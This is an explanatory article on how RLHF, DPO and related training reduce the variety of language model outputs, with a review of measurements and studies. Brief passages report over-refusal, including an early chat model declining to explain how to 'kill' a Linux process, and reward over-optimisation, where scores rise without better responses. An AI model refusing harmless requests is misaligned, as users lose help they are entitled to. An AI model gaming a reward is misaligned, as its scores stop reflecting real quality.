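# Why training language models on human feedback makes their answers more alike and more cautious

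## How training on human feedback works and how variety is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which response is better. OpenAI established the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method widely known. RLHF and related methods turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. When a user asks the trained model the same open-ended question many times, its answers usually resemble one another more than the original model's do. They lean towards familiar ideas and phrasing, and they are often more guarded. Researchers call the loss of variety *mode collapse* or *diversity collapse*, and some use *strategy collapse* when one approach to a task displaces the others.

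One request, "Tell me a joke about coffee", is enough to follow the training from start to finish.

### From text prediction to a reward score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which researchers call a *policy*. If the prompt asks for a joke about coffee, for example, the policy gives some probability to every possible reply, including replies that aren't jokes.

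Developers start from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. After the coffee request, a base model may produce a joke, a list of further requests or a forum thread about bad jokes, since all of these follow such a sentence somewhere online. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The largest base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI developed from Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

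*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) produces this question-and-answer behaviour. Developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples. The training method is the same as for the base model, except that only the response counts towards the error. After SFT, the model answers the coffee request with a joke nearly every time. Its jokes also reflect whoever wrote the examples, so the range of jokes can narrow before anyone compares responses.

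Next, people see two responses to the same request and pick one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers do this at every turn of a conversation. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the developers would know what to train against. The company mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Raters in such tasks aren't asked about variety, and someone choosing the better of two coffee jokes can't tell whether the model has already told the same joke to many other people.

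A *reward model* then learns to predict these choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

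Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If joke A has a reward of 2 and joke B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

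The formula also reduces disagreement among raters to a difference in reward. If 60% of raters prefer a pun and 40% prefer a dry one-liner, the best-fitting rewards differ by about 0.4, and the pun ranks higher. The reward model cannot separately record that a large minority preferred the one-liner.

### Raising the reward without leaving the starting point

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy by reinforcement learning. The algorithm takes a prompt, draws several responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy's parameters. Methods of this family are *policy-gradient* methods, and their basic update is

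$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, and $A$, the *advantage*, for how far the response scored above or below what the algorithm expected. The remaining factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response $y$ more probable.

Suppose the policy draws four coffee jokes, with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2. One update makes the best joke more probable and the worst less probable, and the two average jokes contribute nothing. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability the best joke gains must come from other responses. The algorithm then draws a new batch from the updated policy, which is slightly more likely to produce the best joke again. A joke that the policy never draws gets no direct credit, even if it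 would have earned a high reward.

Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that an objective made of reward alone penalises any probability on responses short of the best, until the policy shrinks to a degenerate distribution that produces only the top scorers. The thesis separates this from the problem of a faulty reward, since it would happen even with a perfect judge of coffee jokes. A faulty reward adds a further danger, which Lambert calls over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped getting better.

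RLHF therefore usually includes a charge for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The full objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. To estimate the divergence, the algorithm draws responses from the policy and averages $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over them. If the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If the reference model gives four jokes a probability of 25% each and the policy gives one of them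 a probability of 100%, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39, and the penalty is 1.39β.

The direction of the comparison affects variety. Lambert explains that this form of the penalty is severe when the policy favours text to which the reference model assigns low probability, such as gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The reverse divergence would penalise the policy for failing to cover responses that are likely under the reference model. The usual penalty therefore does more to prevent strange responses than to preserve the full range of likely ones. The objective's exact solution reweights the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward.

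Developers can pursue it in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with early RLHF, trains an extra model to predict, at each token, the reward the response will receive. This prediction replaces the simple average in the example above. PPO also limits each step. Once a token in a successful response has become more probable by a set proportion, PPO stops using the current batch to raise its probability.

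Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the extra model. It draws a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division makes small differences count for more when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. GRPO is common in training with *verifiable rewards*, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. The check might confirm the answer to a maths problem or run a software test, but no such check exists for a coffee joke. Lambert notes that many recipes for training with verifiable rewards switch off the KL penalty.

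Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It works directly on stored comparisons between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty, but its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative probability under the reference model. In practice, both responses often become less probable, with the rejected one falling further. Researchers do not fully understand where the lost probability goes, though some suspect it goes to responses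 that nobody compared.

Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy any further, so the policy stays as varied as before. The system draws n jokes, scores them with the reward model and shows the user only the top one. According to Lambert, the resulting outputs typically stay much closer to the reference model, measured by KL divergence, than those of a policy trained with PPO.

### Measuring variety

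Rewards in this process and ordinary accuracy scores are assigned to each response separately, so a model that tells the same excellent joke about coffee every time gets a high average score. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a case from research on AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Researchers have to compare responses with one another to detect such a loss.

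The basic mathematical quantity is *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads its probability widely and zero when one response has all of it:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Four equally likely jokes have an entropy of 1.39. If one joke takes 97% and the other three take 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. Raising *e* to these values gives an effective number of jokes, which is easier to interpret. It is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. But entropy treats every distinct string as a separate outcome, so a policy that spreads its probability over ten thousand rewordings of one pun has high entropy even though a listener would hear the same joke each time.

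Researchers therefore also sample responses and measure how much they differ. *Per-input diversity* is the difference among responses to the same prompt, such as sixteen answers to the coffee request. *Across-input diversity* is the difference among responses to different prompts, such as one joke each about coffee, tea and trains. A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a model with one fixed joke per subject has no per-input diversity but may have high across-input diversity. Another model might tell many different coffee jokes but build its jokes on every subject from the same few templates, which lowers its across-input diversity.

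Sampling settings also affect measured variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from each of 13 related models. They used the same temperature for all of them, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, although the recommended value for the base model was higher. If the settings differed, a difference between two models could come from the sampling instead of the training.

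The measures that need the least computation count words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and a *distinct n-gram* score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Longer responses repeat more words, so some versions, including the one Karouzos and colleagues used, compare the number of different n-grams with the number expected from random draws. The invented jokes below show the weakness of all such counts.

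| One pun, three wordings | Three puns, one pattern |
|---|---|
| Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged. | Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged. |
| Somebody mugged my espresso, so officers are investigating. | Why did the coffee quit the office? It got ground down. |
| A latte walks into a station to report a mugging. | Why did the coffee leave the party? It got roasted. |
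| 24 distinct words out of 28 (86%) | 16 distinct words out of 31 (52%) |

By this count the left-hand column is much more varied, although it contains only one joke. The same thing happens with real models. In one model that Karouzos and colleagues tested on story prompts, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

That measure of meaning was *embedding distance*. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then average the distances between all pairs of responses, and an average of 0 means that the responses are identical in meaning. A good embedding model should place the three mugging jokes close together.

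Another approach is to check whether responses contradict each other. A classifier labels each pair by whether one response follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. This works better for opinions and factual claims than for jokes, which rarely contradict each other. Contradictions may reflect a real range of views or an incoherent model, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which they had found in one of their models.

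The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), extends the idea of an effective number from strings to meanings. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, sets out the calculation. Researchers build a table of the similarity between every pair of n responses and scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1. They then compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, numbers that describe how many independent directions the table contains. These are never negative and sum to 1, so they behave like probabilities, and the score is *e* raised to their entropy:

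$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all responses are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. Four responses made up of two unrelated jokes, each told twice, score exactly 2. If an embedding model gave every pair in the left-hand column of the table a similarity of 0.9 and every pair in the right-hand column 0.2, the Vendi scores would be about 1.3 and 2.9, the opposite ranking to the word count. Unlike most other scores, the Vendi score is a number of different responses, so a fall from 4 to 2 means that half the variety has gone.

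Embedding-based measures of variety depend on how well the embedding model captures meaning. Tevet and Berant devised a test for this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They asked crowdworkers to write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content, and encouraged varied wording in both cases, so that a measure could pass only by detecting the difference in content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures of wording and measures of content agree poorly, and that the content measures are more reliable. It also found that a random set of sentences can score as diverse on both. A diversity score is therefore of little use without a measure of quality.

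### Which changes count as a loss

People who complain that RLHF makes models bland may mean any of three changes. The first is less variety across a set of responses. The second is that individual responses become more typical, meaning closer to what readers would expect or more probable under a base model. The third is more caution about what the model will do for the user, which shows in refusals, hedges and warnings.

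These changes often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A model that tells the same surreal coffee joke every time has lost its variety without becoming typical. One that chooses freely among fifty well-worn puns is typical but still fairly varied. A model that answers every coffee request with a freshly worded reminder about caffeine intake is cautious, yet it might score very well on measures of variety based on word counts. Fixing one of these problems may therefore do nothing for the others.

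The training is partly meant to narrow the model's range, since a base model's output includes junk text from forums, false statements and insults. Bai and colleagues also set out to encourage polite refusal of harmful requests, but they warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm produces "safe" responses that fail to address what the person needs. A familiar form of this is *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which only means stopping a program.

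Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of narrowing on tasks with checkable answers by measuring embedding distance among all 16 responses to a prompt, and again among only the correct ones. Suppose a base model gets a maths problem wrong in ten different ways and right in three. If training removes the ten errors and keeps the three solutions, diversity falls overall but not among the correct responses, and nothing of value is lost. If it also removes two of the solutions, diversity among the correct responses falls too, which is a real loss. Jokes, stories and advice have no answer key, so making the same distinction there depends on someone's judgement of which alternatives were good.

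*Mode collapse* fairly consistently means that probability concentrates on one or a few peaks ("modes") of the distribution, but the meaning of *strategy collapse* varies. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses it for training on verifiable rewards, when probability gathers on a single method of reasoning. The paper distinguishes harmless pruning of methods from a contraction that puts useful ones out of reach. *UpSkill* (2026), a study of training for varied responses, uses the term for runs that break down into gibberish or endless repetition of a phrase. For models that learn from human feedback, the term is more useful when it means convergence on one way of responding even where the wording still varies, as in the left-hand column of coffee jokes.

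## What has been observed in released models

The phrase *mode collapse* spread among users of language models after November 2022, when a researcher who writes as Janus posted *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. Janus (2022) compared two models that OpenAI then offered to developers, the original GPT-3 (davinci), which only continued text, and text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", davinci's replies varied widely, while text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that the question had no single answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. This was a cautious reply to a question that has a plain answer. Text-davinci-002 also often gave its next token a probability above 99%, so sampling again produced almost the same text.

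Janus first suspected that OpenAI's training examples included stock replies to controversial questions and that text-davinci-002 applied them too widely. Other prompts made this explanation look incomplete. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Under other wordings, the most likely number was sometimes 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. Janus also had text-davinci-002 continue a comic story, in the style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer who represents a Google chatbot. The lawyer kept walking out when the story had barely begun, although OpenAI's training data is unlikely to have contained much like this.

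Raising the temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if the training had merely acted like a lower temperature. A setting of 1.4 changed little, and by 1.9 the text had become incoherent without becoming usefully varied. Janus then altered words in the middle of the reply about bugs and let the model continue. The new text usually fit the change at first, then returned to the old ending, sometimes word for word. Janus called such endings *attractors*. The most extreme example came from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A model there had been trained too heavily towards positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party however they began.

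The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Later that month, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus corrected this mistake, which many others had shared, and reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. A commenter relayed OpenAI's description of the method, which was to fine-tune the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. This is supervised fine-tuning, although human ratings were used to select part of the data. According to another commenter, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied their behaviour, so the correction removed the main evidence against RLHF but did not rule it out as a cause.

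Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the work, followed up by testing a model that OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) compared text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model for both. It measured the entropy of the next token where the prompt called for a number between 0 and 100. The RLHF model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two. The lawyer's exit also appeared without tuning. In six of ten continuations by davinci, an untuned model, someone left within a few lines, though the temperature was 0.3, which itself favours predictable text.

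These results undercut the claim that RLHF always narrows a model more than fine-tuning does, but they could not establish much else. Two of the four prompts imitated a programmer's session at a computer instead of a request to an assistant, and OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Single-token probabilities also reveal little about the repetition that users complain about. One commenter pointed out that a model's stories can have many plausible next words at every step and still all end at a wedding. The follow-up also cited contrary evidence from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which RLHF left the model's probabilities less well calibrated.

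### Similar answers from one model and from many

Later studies compared whole responses to many prompts. The largest, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected real requests from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 of them and kept the 26,070 that allow many good answers, naming the collection Infinity-Chat. One user wanted a joke about electric vehicles, and another a new feature for a smartwatch for older people. Creative writing accounts for 58% of the requests and brainstorming for 15%.

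The main experiments used 100 of these requests. Three people judged whether each request was open-ended, and a majority agreed that 89 were. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, and the team used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Within a single model, the average similarity of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

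Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, although a shared developer makes that less surprising. Answers varied only slightly more on the requests that people judged to have the most possible answers, with an average similarity of 0.80 against 0.84 for the rest.

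In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, gathered 50 answers from each, and reduced the answers' embeddings to two dimensions to plot them. Most of the points fell in one large region around "time is a river", and a smaller region held variations on "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed that the models' metaphors for time form two clusters, rivers and weaving. They obtained 2,150 of the original team's answers, from 43 models, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, behind thieves. The rest were scattered over many rarer comparisons. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, the river's share was 80.5%. The two-cluster description was therefore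 wrong, but correcting it makes the answers look even more concentrated on one idea. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how alike the models' metaphors are in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river in one and a thief in the other. The typical pair scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from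 answering the same question, but not all of it does.

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the two clusters as regions visible in a two-dimensional plot and treat the unrelated answers only as a guide to the scale. Neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The comparison matters for the river metaphor because people have commonly used it for time since Heraclitus.

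Jiang and colleagues had people score 15 answers to each of 50 requests and compare ten further pairs of answers per request. Twenty-five people judged each item, for a total of 31,250 ratings. Preference datasets often have about three ratings per item, too few to tell a mediocre answer from one that some people love and others dislike. The team then compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to each answer. These measures matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

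This could contribute to a loss of variety. If people like two coffee jokes equally but the reward model scores one higher, reinforcement learning will favour that joke. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. When answers have nearly equal average ratings, even a very good judge's scores will correlate poorly with those ratings, because there are hardly any real differences to predict.

### Comparisons with people and with base models

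*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared how varied models' and people's answers are. Each of 20 models answered 1,100 prompts ten times. Two answers counted as different if a user who had seen one would still benefit from seeing the other, so a story with new names and the same plot would not count as different. A classifier trained on 1,000 pairs the researchers had labelled applied this rule, and it agreed with them on 79% of a separate test set. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution.

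Within a model family, larger models often gave less varied answers. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers, and the largest gave 3.0. But some of the variety in small models is of little use. The smallest Llama model gave 6.7 different answers, the most of any model, but scored only 2.8 out of 10 on a second measure that also counted quality, below GPT-4o's 3.3. The smallest Gemma model did best on that measure too, with 4.6. A reward model supplied the quality scores, so they reflect whatever preferences it had learned.

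*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) covers the most recent models and uses much shorter answers. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times each and asked for a single word. The test avoids the dispute over embeddings because it matches words exactly. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. That word is rare in ordinary English, so these answers are typical of language models but not of the text they learned from. Of the words the models gave in each category, their favourite was also the most common in ordinary English in only 14 of the 96 categories.

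Parikh compared 20 of the categories with a psychological study in which US undergraduates listed examples of each. The most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, against 36% of the students' first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For instance, 14% of the students named oranges as their first fruit, but oranges appear in only 3 of 828 model answers. Pooling the answers could hide differences in how often each model or student answered, so Parikh also counted each model only once in the 14 categories with full data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The comparison is still imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could and were a narrow group from around 2004.

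The census runs to early October 2026 and includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of the year. Newer models are not always more alike. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among those of all the other models, in bits, where each extra bit means half as likely. Scores fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's scores fell until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of any model, 1.0, but several later Claude models scored higher, with Sonnet 5.5 reaching 2.0. When Parikh compared models of similar size across all the major families, there was no clear trend.

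The sameness can carry over into what people write. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that writers who had help from GPT-4 produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. In the same year, Anderson and colleagues reported that people who brainstormed with a language model came up with more similar ideas without noticing. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with an instruction-tuned model produced texts that were less varied in content. Parikh, who cites all three studies, notes that Padmakumar and He traced this effect to the tuned model.

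Unlike these comparisons with people, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares a model before and after tuning. It tests the base version of Llama 3.1 against four tuned versions, which are Meta's Llama Instruct and Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after its full training. West and Potts asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model already chose 7 most often, but the tuned models chose it far more often, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread by a standard statistical measure.

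When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the tuned ones repeated numbers too rarely. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. The base model's sequences did too, but the tuned models' sequences most often had none. People make the same mistake when they try to look random.

West and Potts also had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the larger, 70-billion-parameter models.

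| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, full training | −34 | −34 |
| Llama Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The base model did best in both games at both model sizes. A player who chose moves at random would do better still, so these scores measure unpredictability more than skill. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, though the tuned models tended to write more pleasant ones. Some of the loss was already present after supervised fine-tuning. None of the four tuned versions was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, the method Janus had originally blamed. Meta combined fine-tuning and DPO with a step that keeps only the best of several sampled answers,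 and Tülu's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards.

### Why released models cannot settle the cause

Companies keep most details of their training private, so outsiders can easily guess wrong about it, as happened with text-davinci-002. Janus discussed that model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months before learning how OpenAI had trained it. Even an accurate training history would leave several steps as possible causes. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, yet V3.2 gave much less conventional answers in the one-word census, scoring 3.2 bits to V3-0324's 1.6. The difference must come from something DeepSeek did after training the base model, but it changed both the further training and the reinforcement learning.

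How a company runs a finished model also affects its answers. In Parikh's tests, 47 of the 105 models gave equally varied answers at requested temperatures of 0 and 1, which suggests that the services running them ignored the setting. Another 25 models reason before answering by default but let users turn this off. With reasoning off, their average score rose from 1.5 to 2.1 bits, so reasoning accounted for some of the similarity in their answers.

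Similarity between different companies' models is even weaker evidence, because the models learn from many of the same web pages and developers also train them on text that other models wrote. A habit that began with RLHF at one company could therefore reach another through ordinary fine-tuning data. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and text from other models as possible explanations for the overlap they found, but do not claim to have identified the cause.

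The models' answers may also be alike before any tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, as an assistant might, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers, close to the share among the tuned models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. With the same opening, 85% of the metaphors from the base version of Olmo 3 and 76% of those from the base version of Qwen3 were about thieves. Human feedback had not directly shaped any of the three models. But base models learn from the web, which now contains many conversations with tuned assistants, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because it was trained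 on more text of this kind.

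## Controlled comparisons of training stages

Researchers who train a model themselves can test it before and after each stage while keeping the base model and the prompts the same. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, then used PPO, with a KL penalty, to train the fine-tuned model to earn higher reward.

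### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from a model before and after RLHF. They measured how much summaries of the same post differed (per-input diversity) and how much summaries of different posts differed (across-input diversity), comparing their wording, their meaning and whether they contradicted each other.

After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. The contradiction measure did not differ meaningfully in either case.

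The researchers repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The table gives scores for the smallest model (125 million parameters) and the largest (6.7 billion). Higher scores mean more variety.

| Measure | Smallest, SFT | Smallest, RLHF | Largest, SFT | Largest, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same post, wording | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same post, meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
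| Same post, contradiction | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Different posts, wording | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Different posts, meaning | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Different posts, contradiction | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, the largest OPT model gave nearly the same summary all 16 times it summarized a post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. The contradiction measure also fell for this model, so the lack of a difference in the LLaMA run may not hold generally. Kirk and colleagues consider the drop in variety across different inputs the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. That finding is much less secure than the drop in variety for a single input, because the drop across inputs was small for LLaMA and absent for the largest OPT model.

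Best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, helps separate the effect of the reward model's scoring from the effect of training on it. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as those of the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 also judged them better than the RLHF model's summaries. The reward model's scoring therefore cannot fully explain why the RLHF model's summaries vary less from post to post, and on this task better summaries did not require that loss of variety. But best-of-16 takes far more compute to run, and RLHF did better when the researchers compared the two methods on following instructions.

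Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 and found that larger weights lowered per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. They had expected larger weights to preserve diversity by pulling the model more strongly towards the fine-tuned model, whose outputs are more varied. The objective cannot explain the result, because with a large enough weight its best solution is the fine-tuned model. The cause must lie in how the training approached that solution, but the experiment does not identify it.

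### Longer answers and other training methods

Kirk and colleagues also ran early diversity tests on models trained to follow general instructions, which often call for longer answers than summaries of Reddit posts. They found no meaningful differences between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, worked poorly on long answers, and RLHF had made the answers even longer. The SFT examples also came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so the SFT model may already have copied some of its narrowness, leaving less diversity for RLHF to remove.

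*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on this task, using the same base model and largely the same test prompts. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, while ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and uses no reference model. The methods differed little on an average of three diversity measures. On embedding distance alone, however, every method except ORPO gave answers that were closer in meaning than those of the SFT model.

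This suggests that the earlier null result came partly from the measures used. Janiak and colleagues added safety data during preference training that the SFT model had never seen, so preference training itself may not have caused the whole drop.

The choice of measure can also change which stage appears responsible. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole responses. In its controlled runs, supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so a loss at one level need not appear at the other. Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

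### Three training routes from one base model

Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF starting from the fine-tuned model, so their results do not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues could measure that step too because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models after every stage of training. They tested 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions about values.

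The versions follow three routes from the same base model:

- **Think** learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT data, about 2.2 million examples, comes from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. It then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
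- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. It has six versions, trained on different kinds of reward.

The next table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
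| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The SFT figure for Instruct needs careful interpretation because its training started from the Think model after SFT, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it.

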